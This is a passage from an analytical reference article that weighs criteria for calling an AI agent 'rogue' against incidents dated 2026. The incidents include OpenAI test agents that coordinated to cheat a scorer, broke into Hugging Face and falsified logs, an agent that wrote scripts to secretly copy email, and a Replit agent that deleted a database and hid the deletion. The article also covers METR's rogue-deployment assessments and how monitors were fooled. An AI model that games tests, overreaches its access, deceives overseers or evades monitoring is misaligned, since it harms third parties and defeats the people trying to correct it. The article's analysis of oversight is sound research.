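One way to identify the agents' assigned goal is to go by the literal instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. An agent could read the warning as a prohibition or as information about how it would be graded. Most of these agents acted as though it were information about grading, since they put enormous effort into avoiding a fail. On this reading, they kept the goal OpenAI gave them, which was to pass, but broke its rules about how to do so.

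OpenAI instead intended to measure whether a model could exploit a vulnerability by itself, and a flag obtained in any other way is no evidence of that. By this standard, the agents had diverged by 9 July, when they were already trying to fool the scorer but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. An agent that submitted a flag it got through a shortcut would have diverged just as clearly, even if it harmed nobody.

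We could also ask whether OpenAI would have approved the agents' plan if consulted. It would have rejected the break-in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But OpenAI also says that users sometimes want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones in training.

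OpenAI would have rejected the attack, but its training had encouraged the habits that led to it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original and copied it, and the training process scored this as a success. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

| What an agent might do | By the literal instructions | By OpenAI's intention | By what OpenAI would approve |
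|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the task is impossible and stop | Fails the task | An honest result | Presumably fine |
| Hand in a flag worked out by a shortcut | Right goal, forbidden method | Defeats the test | Rejected as a pass, though worth knowing about |
| Ask another agent for help | Apparently not mentioned | Against the design, since agents were to work alone | Rejected here, though OpenAI trains models to cooperate through an official channel |
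| Break into Hugging Face for clues about the scorer | Right goal, forbidden method | Defeats the test | Rejected |
| Spoil its own attempt to help the others | Gives up the goal | Defeats the test | Presumably rejected |

The last row describes a real event, which may be the clearest divergence. Several of the agents' projects needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task. Many of the agents that agreed believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. But one agent with a very large budget left hesitated until others persuaded it. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational".

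OpenAI had not mentioned the good of the group in any of its instructions. One researcher pointed out to METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have carried that habit into a setting where nobody wanted it.

### Can an obedient agent be rogue?

Critics in Techdirt, a law scholar in Singularity Hub and the writer Eoin Higgins argue that the incident was specification gaming, and that calling the agents rogue excuses OpenAI. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an objective in a way its author did not want. OpenAI called the incident "reward hacking", which means much the same. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, also saw no hostility in the agent's behavior. He told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it.

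OpenAI can be blamed for several of its decisions. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the person on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day after rebuilding the server that agents had taken over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI chose the tasks, the model and the level of safeguards itself, though it attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

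Stuart Russell takes the other side. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the agents, after breaking into Hugging Face, "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI". The quote conflates two episodes. Agents did take control of some of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, but OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and some of the agents responsible ran on a different model. The correction doesn't weaken Russell's point much, because OpenAI lost control of its agents in both episodes.

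It seems that an agent can be rogue while pursuing the objective it was given, and if so, the critics and Russell don't contradict each other. Suppose the travel agency tells a booking agent to find a customer the cheapest flight, and the agent gets into another customer's account and spends her loyalty points on the fare. The agency would switch the agent off at once, even though it was following its objective.

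We already use the word this way for people. Nick Leeson, whose trades destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, was the best-known "rogue trader" of his time. His job was to make money for the bank, and he was rogue because he took risks nobody had authorised and hid the losses. Calling him rogue described his conduct without settling who else was at fault, and the official inquiry blamed both Leeson and the bank's poor internal controls.

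The critics could reply that the word "rogue" is harmful in headlines, where readers rarely stop to consider who is to blame. Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face attack a "rogue AI incident", and a reader who saw only that phrase might well picture the makers as victims of software that had turned on them. That is a fair reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that the agents were under control.

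If the critics are right that the cause was specification gaming, the finding is still worrying. A developer could treat a malicious model as an anomaly, but OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. Any of them might do something similar, given a hard enough task, enough time and a way out.

### Scripts that never ran

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent seemed to diverge without doing any harm. The agent, an internal research model in training, was asked to write a document about health and fitness priorities. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock 2026) describes what happened after the software shortened the record of the agent's work, the same process that made Summer Yue's agent lose its instruction to wait.

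When the agent resumed, it looked for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. It didn't find one, so it proposed writing a helper script that would add an extra recipient to outgoing email, and in its reasoning it called this recipient an "attacker". It wrote scripts that would have secretly copied email to an unauthorised address, and it continued after seeing its real task again. It never ran the scripts, and no email went out.

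OpenAI is uncertain of the cause, but Hindustan Times quotes it as saying the behaviour "might be rooted in" training models to resist prompt injections, which are commands hidden in text to hijack an agent that reads it. The model may have seen so many examples of hijacked agents in training that, when it lost track of its task, it imitated one. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when it saw what it was supposed to be doing.

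The scripts were a divergence by all three standards, because the instructions did not ask for them, OpenAI did not intend them, and it would have rejected them. But it is doubtful that the agent had a goal that the scripts served. An agent that wanted to steal email would have had a reason to run them, or at least to try. The Hugging Face agents are the reverse case, since they pursued a goal for days with great ingenuity, and that goal was close to the one OpenAI had given them.

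Goal divergence is the only one of the five criteria by which this agent counts as rogue. OpenAI owned it and could switch it off, it did not resist, and somebody found the scripts before they did any damage. Nobody can yet say whether the agent was dangerous or merely confused.

### How anyone could know an agent's goal

Behaviour is the most obvious evidence of a goal, but the same behaviour often fits several goals. An agent that downloads a private dataset may be looking for the answers, looking for clues about the marking, or exploring out of curiosity. What an agent does when an action stops being useful is better evidence. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the message board assigned others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym tasks. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. That suggests it cared about the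 test and not about Hugging Face, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Agents openly planned in it to deceive the scorer, and METR found that they didn't seem to expect the scorer to read it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its actions at some point, so the reasoning may be a better guide than that record. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. A model that had learned to expect punishment for what it wrote might write less frankly.

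Reading the agents' reasoning was also a problem. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to recheck the case, it suggested that the first had made too much of the incident. METR noticed no outright lies, but it isn't confident it would have caught any. It also says it did not inspect the motive counts in detail.

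Repeated trials are slower but give more convincing evidence, because researchers can change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. The impossible tasks accidentally provided a rough trial of this kind. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. If the agents had just liked breaking into things, those with solvable tasks would have had as much reason to join in.

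After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In early results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the standing instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This resembles the shutdown experiments, in which clearer instructions removed most of the interference, and it suggests that the agents had no fixed aim of getting out. But the result comes from OpenAI's own test and concerns how models behave in a product. The incident happened in research, where those instructions were missing.

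Neither trial shows what the same agents would do with a different task and higher stakes. METR did not have permission to investigate that or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, shortly before METR agreed to investigate, it had called for companies to log such incidents and examine the "motives" behind the worst of them, preferably with independent researchers.

### Small divergences everywhere

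Goal divergence is the closest of the five criteria to a cause of harm. An agent without an owner or a monitor does no damage unless something else goes wrong, and a diverging goal is a large part of what can go wrong. The harm in this case also depended on the agents' ability to find one another and break into a company. A weaker model with an impossible task would probably have failed and stopped.

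The problem with this criterion is that almost every agent diverges a little. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes an agent that took someone's money during a test to pay a transaction fee. Few people would call that minor, but it differs only in degree from adding a seat with more legroom. Suppose that one in five of the 1,000 harmless agents in the made-up population sometimes takes a shortcut that its deployer would reject. The criterion would flag those 200 agents, and even if it also flagged all ten dangerous ones, only one flag in 21 would be correct.

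Some dangerous agents have no divergent goal. The thieves' stolen model has the same goal as the thieves, and Google's Gemini got into three real companies because, according to Google, it mistook them for part of its test. Whether Gemini had a divergent goal would have mattered little to those companies, and Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in if OpenAI had ordered it.

The criterion can give an early warning, but only if someone is reading what the agents write. The agents on the message board had been trying to cheat for more than two days before the attack began, and had described what they were doing in thousands of messages. OpenAI says that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but the evidence certainly existed at the time.

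A deployer can check what an agent is about to do without settling what it wants. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review any action that needs special permission before it goes ahead, and in preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs. It would probably not have caught the email scripts, because an agent doesn't normally need special permission to write a file, so the reviewer would have had nothing to look at until something tried to run them.

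## Which criterion best tracks danger

The five criteria disagree about almost every case. The table rates nine cases on each criterion and lists the harm each case caused. Tornado Cash is not an AI agent, but it is the only entry that nobody has the power to recall. "Unknown" under shutdown resistance usually means that nobody is known to have ordered the agent to stop.

| Case | No owner | No monitoring | No recall | Shutdown resistance | Goal divergence | Harm |
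|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Unknown | Partly met | A false public attack on one volunteer |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Not met | Met | Not met | Unknown | Partly met | Theft of non-public files and credentials, apparently no medical records |
| Spore.fun's agents | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Not met | Little beyond buyers' losses on tokens |
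| Tornado Cash | Met | Partly met | Met | Not met | Not met | Alleged help to money launderers |
| Models in Palisade's shutdown tests | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Partly met | None |
| Summer Yue's email agent | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Loss of more than 200 messages |
| Gemini in three companies | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Entry into three companies' systems, extent not public |
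| The Hugging Face agents | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Unknown | Met | Control of parts of another company's systems, theft of four private code repositories |
| The agent that wrote email scripts | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | None |

Several entries are matters of judgement. The Medicare agent only partly meets the divergence criterion because it was still trying to answer OpenAI's question, but a reader who counts forbidden methods as divergence would mark it as met. The Hugging Face agents partly meet the monitoring criterion because OpenAI's tools raised alerts that nobody understood in time.

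### Misses and false alarms

The Medicare, Gemini and Hugging Face agents got into other organisations' systems, so a good criterion should flag them. The ownership criterion misses all three. Recall partly flags the Hugging Face agents and misses the other two. Monitoring flags the Medicare agent and partly flags the Hugging Face agents. Goal divergence flags the Hugging Face agents and partly flags the Medicare agent, but it misses Gemini, which, according to Google, mistook the companies for part of its test. Shutdown resistance flags none of the three, and the only case it clearly flags is a laboratory test in which nothing was at stake.

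Goal divergence also flags the agent that wrote the email scripts, which did no harm. The monitoring criterion's apparent lack of false alarms is misleading, because harmless agents that nobody watches don't make the news. The made-up population of 1,010 agents included 700 of them. The table probably understates that criterion's successes too, because it can't include an unwatched agent whose harm nobody discovered.

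Nine hand-picked cases can illustrate the criteria but can't measure how well each one tracks danger. Most were chosen because one criterion was the main issue, so each criterion was bound to do well on at least one case. Harm done is also only a rough guide to danger, which depends on what an agent could be expected to do. The email scripts, for example, might have done a great deal of damage if the agent had run them.

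### A simple model of expected harm

The following model is this reference's own. It shows how the criteria fit together, and nobody has tested it against data.

Expected harm = p × r × (N + S)

Here p is the chance that the agent acts against its deployer's wishes, and r is the harm it does per hour once it starts. N is the number of hours until someone notices, and S is the number of hours from then until the last instance stops.

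Goal divergence bears on p, monitoring on N, and recall and shutdown resistance on S. Ownership affects both N and S because it determines whether anyone is responsible for noticing and stopping the agent. None of the five criteria bears on r, which depends on what the agent can do and what it can reach.

Suppose the travel agency runs a pricing agent and a refunds agent, and either would cost the agency £100 for every hour after it went wrong. The pricing agent has a 20 per cent chance of going wrong, but an employee would notice within an hour and stop it within another. The refunds agent has only a 1 per cent chance, but nobody would notice for about six weeks.

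| Agent | p | N | S | Expected harm | With r = £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent, watched | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4r | £40 |
| Refunds agent, unwatched | 0.01 | 999 | 1 | 10r | £1,000 |
| Pricing agent, hiding and resisting | 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | 220r | £22,000 |

The refunds agent is twenty times less likely to go wrong than the pricing agent, but its expected harm is 25 times as high. Even if the pricing agent were certain to go wrong, its expected harm would be only 2r while the employee was watching it. The refunds agent would have the same expected harm with a 0.2 per cent chance of going wrong. On these numbers, whether anyone is watching an agent matters much more than what its goals are.

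The ranking reverses in the table's last row. Comparing the watched and unwatched agents assumes that N and S depend only on the people around the agent. That is fair for an agent that overcharges customers because it misread a currency, since it has no reason to hide the mistake. But an agent with a goal that its deployer would reject may be unable to reach the goal if somebody notices, so it has a reason to lengthen N and S. If the pricing agent can hide what it is doing for 1,000 hours and then resist attempts to stop it for another 100, its expected harm is 22 times that of the refunds agent.

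The pricing agent, having gone wrong, would not always manage to hide and resist for that long, so let c be the chance that it does. Its expected harm is then 0.2r × (2(1 − c) + 1,100c), which equals the refunds agent's 10r when c is about 4.4 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on whether c is above or below that figure, and nobody seems to have measured c. METR found that the Hugging Face agents' efforts to trick the scorer included trying to tamper with logs, but that doesn't show how often they would have fooled an employee who was looking.

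An agent has already lengthened both N and S in ordinary commercial use. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe how the Replit agent deleted a customer's database and then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion. It also falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. They see this as a rudimentary form of self-preservation. The agent may instead have been trying to make the database pass its checks, but its motive makes no difference to N or S.

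### When somebody has noticed

The end of N is harder to identify than the formula suggests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' message board began on 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and getting internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled the compromised server on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

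For the message board, N is therefore two weeks if we count until someone at OpenAI noticed, and 69 days if we count until 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The longer figure belongs in the formula, because the team's observation in May didn't lead anyone to stop the agents.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that controlling something requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. On 27 June the sensing worked, but the decision-making failed when the person on call let the test continue. None of the five criteria covers someone who has seen the evidence, can stop the agent and decides not to.

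S can also continue after the agents responsible have stopped, because stopping every instance does not remove what the instances have stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to a server.

### Where the model fails

In the model, harm builds up at a steady rate until somebody stops the agent. The Medicare agent seems to have finished in about an hour, so multiplying its hourly harm by the 1,296 hours that passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident would vastly overstate the harm. A better formula would count only the hours in which the agent was active or its effects kept growing. If an agent destroys the only copy of a database in its first minute, N and S hardly matter. The deployer can prevent that harm only by lowering p or keeping the agent away from the database.

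But the formula underestimates harm when agents multiply. Suppose one copy of an agent does £100 of harm a day, and the number of copies doubles every day. The formula, which assumes a constant rate of harm, gives £1,000 over ten days, but the real total is £102,300. Stopping the agents a day earlier would prevent about half of that, so acting quickly matters far more than it would if the harm were steady.

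The chance that one agent misbehaves can also depend on what the others are doing. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack partly to agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. One agent paused because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Estimating p by testing one agent alone would miss this kind of pressure.

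Finally, the formula gives the model the thieves stole an expected harm of zero, because the model never acts against its deployers' wishes. To cover criminal use, p would have to be the chance that an agent does harm, whoever wants the harm done. The five criteria would then help even less in estimating p.

### Warning signs in the 2026 literature

During the Cold War, intelligence agencies developed lists of "indicators" to spot preparations for an attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to AI and propose seven indicators, which are behaviours that would suggest people are losing control. They call a documented instance of such a behaviour an "indication". The last column of the table, which applies the model above, is not theirs.

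| Indicator | What the AI system does | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues a conflicting goal in secret while appearing to comply | p and N |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control | N and S |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people | N |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | S |
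| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits | r and S |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues an unintended goal that looked right in training | p |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned as people use and update it | p |

Five of the seven would lengthen N or S, so the list fits the argument that the most worrying agents interfere with being noticed and stopped. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that at their highest warning level, the time between detecting a problem and having to intervene may be too short for people to contain it.

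Their indicators describe what an AI system does, regardless of whether it has an owner or anybody is watching. But an indicator helps only if somebody observes it, as they acknowledge when they discuss poorer countries and conflict zones, where weak oversight could let deceptive behaviour go undetected for long periods.

They sometimes apply the indicators too broadly. They cite an analysis of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, about 12 per cent of which had security vulnerabilities, as an indication of goal misgeneralisation. Yet they attribute the vulnerabilities partly to the models learning from public code with the same flaws. If that counts as a sign of losing control, a deployer would have to worry about most coding assistants.

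Uuk and colleagues assess the evidence for eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control. They rate the evidence for six of them, including reward hacking and strategic deception, "weakly plausible". They rate replication without human help "speculative", because one of the two studies supports it and the other is evidence against it. The evidence leans slightly against situational awareness, which includes knowing when one is being tested.

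Their review gives some reason to rank goal divergence above shutdown resistance. Strategic deception is supported by seven assessments and keeps its rating even under stricter scoring. Self-preservation is supported by only two, both based on artificial crises, and drops to "speculative" under stricter scoring. But they suspect that their sample favours striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. Their evidence also predates all of the 2026 incidents.

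Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, are less doubtful about situational awareness, and write that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. The disagreement is largely about standards, because Uuk and colleagues want to exclude the possibility that a model recognises a test only because it saw the questions in training. However a model recognises a test, if it then behaves better than it would in deployment, the test will give too low an estimate of p.

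Bengio and colleagues attribute loss of control to an AI system's capability, its harmful propensities and its surroundings. Propensity is close to p, while capability and surroundings both affect r, N and S. They divide the surroundings into how critical the systems within the agent's reach are, what access it has and what it has permission to do. An agent that is inclined to take over a power station but can only post library opening hours has a high p and an r near zero.

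When they published this in February 2026, they thought agents still couldn't operate for long enough to cause a loss of control. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated for days, weakens that claim. The attack doesn't refute it, because they were discussing cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and OpenAI did stop its agents.

Bengio and colleagues also report that penalising behaviour that evades oversight can produce a model that evades the monitoring instead. The developer would then record a lower p while N rose, and might mistake a more dangerous model for a safer one.

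### The best case for each criterion

The case for the ownership criterion is that an agent without an owner may have no limit on N or S. Shambaugh noticed the attack on him almost at once, so N was a few hours at most. The agent then ran for about six more days, partly because he couldn't reach the only person who could switch it off. Uuk and colleagues say that the most severe incidents "may not be detectable, attributable, or recoverable from", and an incident that nobody can attribute is hard to stop at its source. However, identifying OpenAI as the owner did not prevent any of its agents' intrusions, so having an owner seems to guarantee very little.

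The arithmetic favors monitoring whenever agents don't hide. Monitoring is also the criterion that catches honest mistakes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a safety engineering method that treats interactions between a system's parts as a possible source of accidents. They stress that a system might create a hazard even if every AI in it operates exactly as its makers trained it. Someone watching the whole system might find such a hazard, which a search for bad goals would miss. But a capable agent can interfere with monitoring, as two of OpenAI's coding agents did.

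Recall can make up for errors in all the other safeguards. If a deployer can reliably stop an agent, it can recover from misjudging the agent's goals or noticing a problem late, as long as the harm is reversible. This is presumably why official definitions emphasize it. The UN panel's definition mentions stopping, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss-of-control risks as those from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". But the ability to stop an agent, which OpenAI had throughout May and June, helps only if somebody decides to use it.

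Resistance to shutdown during real work is probably the hardest sign to explain away, because it means that both p and S are higher than the deployer thought. But a deployer would rarely see it, since an agent that has successfully hidden gets no shutdown order to resist.

Goal divergence can raise p and give an agent a reason to lengthen N and S. In the Hugging Face case, it appeared on 8 May, nine weeks before the attack, when an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task found that it needed files it couldn't reach and tried without success to get internet access that OpenAI had denied it. But many harmless agents also take shortcuts, which is why only one flag in 21 was correct in the made-up population.

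### Predicting danger and deciding when to act

Goal divergence seems to be the best predictor of danger if the agent is capable enough to act on its goal and hide it. Divergence without concealment leaves N and S under human control, so the harm is usually small. Suppose that, in the made-up population, six of the ten dangerous agents hide what they are doing, as do four of the 200 harmless agents that take shortcuts. A deployer that looked for both divergence and concealment would flag ten agents, six of them dangerous, and miss the other four dangerous agents.

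This judgement depends on c being more than a few per cent for capable agents. If agents are bad at hiding from people who are looking, monitoring is the better criterion, and an unwatched agent with ordinary goals would be the bigger worry. The evidence doesn't settle this, but c will probably rise as models improve, unless monitoring improves as quickly.

A criterion that predicts harm well can still be a poor basis for deciding when to act. Someone has to read an agent's reasoning to find out that its goals have diverged, and may find out only after the harm. Before starting an agent, a deployer can check whether anyone will be monitoring it. In the travel agency's case, having an employee check the refunds agent every hour would cut its expected harm from 10r to 0.02r, a factor of 500. Reducing the pricing agent's p from 0.2 to 0.01 would cut its expected harm by a factor of 20, but nobody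 knows a dependable way to reduce p that much.

Lack of monitoring is the better trigger, even though it flags hundreds of harmless agents. A false alarm costs little if the response is to start watching the agent. If monitoring costs £20 an agent, adding it to all 710 flagged agents in the made-up population costs £14,200. That pays for itself if it saves an average of £1,420 on each of the ten dangerous ones. Shutting down the flagged agents would be much worse value, because 700 of them are useful. The deployer can also leave out agents that can't reach anything important, since their r is close to zero.

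If an agent tries to interfere with its monitoring or its off switch, the deployer should respond more strongly, by stopping every instance immediately and working out the motive afterwards. Waiting for an explanation lengthens S in the case where a long S is most dangerous. Some of these alarms will be false, for example when an agent has misunderstood its instructions, but an agent that interferes by mistake still needs its controls repaired.

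A deployer that acts only after a serious incident may not get a second chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and other incidents have come to light since. But it would be right if the next agents to do something similar were better at hiding it, because their actions would then go undetected for too long to serve as a warning.

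## One label or a scale

A plain yes or no fits the nine cases poorly, because ten of their 45 ratings were "partly met". METR handled a similar problem by adding a scale to its label.

Before METR used the term "rogue deployment", Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced it to divide possible catastrophes into those that involve a rogue deployment and those that don't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) keeps a yes-or-no definition, based on whether people know about the agents and have permitted them. It then assesses how robust such a deployment could be, meaning how well it could withstand people's efforts to find it and shut it down.

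The student's forgotten library agent is arguably already a rogue deployment by the definition alone, because nobody knows it is running. A thousand copies of a stolen model hidden on other people's servers are too. The two cases differ in robustness, since a cleaner could end the first by unplugging the old machine, while the second might survive a police search.

METR's assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored its agents. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not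 have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent outside an artificial scenario that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An AI agent would probably have left such notes, because the models METR studied needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks.

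METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible could stay true for years while the situation got much worse, so it is more useful to reassess how robust they are.

### METR's chart of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) collects 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a test environment or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to a user or erasing evidence. Gemini's entry into three companies presumably wouldn't count as overreach if Google is right that it was a mistake, because the agent must have acted knowingly.

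Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

If one of the travel agency's agents added a seat with more legroom and mentioned it in the confirmation, it would be near the bottom on both axes. An agent that spent another customer's loyalty points and wrote a false receipt would be higher on both, but an employee who compared receipts with accounts would catch it. An agent that kept booking flights while the staff searched for it, and gave them forged records, would be at the top of both.

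The model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR infers that routine monitoring could catch all the incidents "if applied". That condition matters, since OpenAI had records of its agent's visit to the Medicare portal for 54 days before anyone acted on them.

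The chart can show agents getting worse. If the two coding agents that OpenAI reported in October did effectively weaken their monitoring, they went beyond anything in the 44 cases, and METR could plot them in a part of the chart that was empty in the spring. A single label would group them with the spring agents.

The counts don't show how often such incidents happen, though. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. Claude may account for so many of the incidents because Anthropic publishes more, rather than because Claude misbehaves far more than other models. METR says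 it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

Opus 4.7 is also an awkward choice of grader, because seven of the incidents involve it. METR later found that AI analysts reading the Hugging Face transcripts tended to side with the agent they were reading about. Any bias probably has little effect here, since the grader only orders incidents within a tier, but a second grader from another company would be an easy check.

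The wider risk report also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of the four could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions. None of the companies had the right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

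METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its large report that autumn was instead about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, the spring finding about robustness is probably out of date.

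### Degrees of lost control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade events instead of agents. They worry that without an accepted definition, some people will raise false alarms over small incidents and others will see loss of control as remote and speculative. They propose three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | What it covers | Where the line falls |
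|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in losses |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion upwards |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | At an existential catastrophe |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation, and they note that none of their boundaries is exact.

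One proposed scale grades an event by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence covers both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the effects it has already set in motion. Halting those effects is like stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which doesn't stand the fallen ones up again.

To see what people mean by loss of control, they read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They converted each price to a score:

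Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs $1 scores 0 and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Every tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points, and the $1.4 billion line is at 62.

The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores 71, so none of them is a deviation. But it seems very unlikely that any of the 2026 incidents cost $1.4 billion, so Summer Yue's deleted emails and the attack on Hugging Face belong to the same degree. The scheme seems useful for showing policymakers that no agent has yet caused a disaster, but poor at distinguishing present-day incidents from one another.

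Stix and colleagues also use the same cost estimate for both axes, because the literature rarely has enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately. They think the two are nearly equivalent for their 12 scenarios. But an agent can score high on one axis and low on the other. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database and then stops has done severe harm, but there is nothing left to interrupt. A library agent that copied itself to thousands of machines would be very persistent but almost harmless. METR's axes were scored separately, so its chart can show such differences.

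Treating loss of control as a scale does help with a disagreement between two official definitions. Under the EU's code of practice, an agent that cheats on a test arguably qualifies as a loss of control, since its user could not reliably direct it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the cheating agent. If the label is yes-or-no, one definition has to be wrong about that agent, but on a scale the definitions differ in their thresholds, which is low in the code and much higher in the report.

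Counting how many of the five criteria an agent meets would not produce a useful scale. Having no owner and having a divergent goal are different kinds of problem, and adding them up doesn't measure how bad either is. The library agent meets three criteria. The Hugging Face agents fully meet one and partly meet two, which makes two if a partial match counts as half. The scale would therefore rank an agent that posts opening hours above several hundred that broke into a company.

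### Labelling acts

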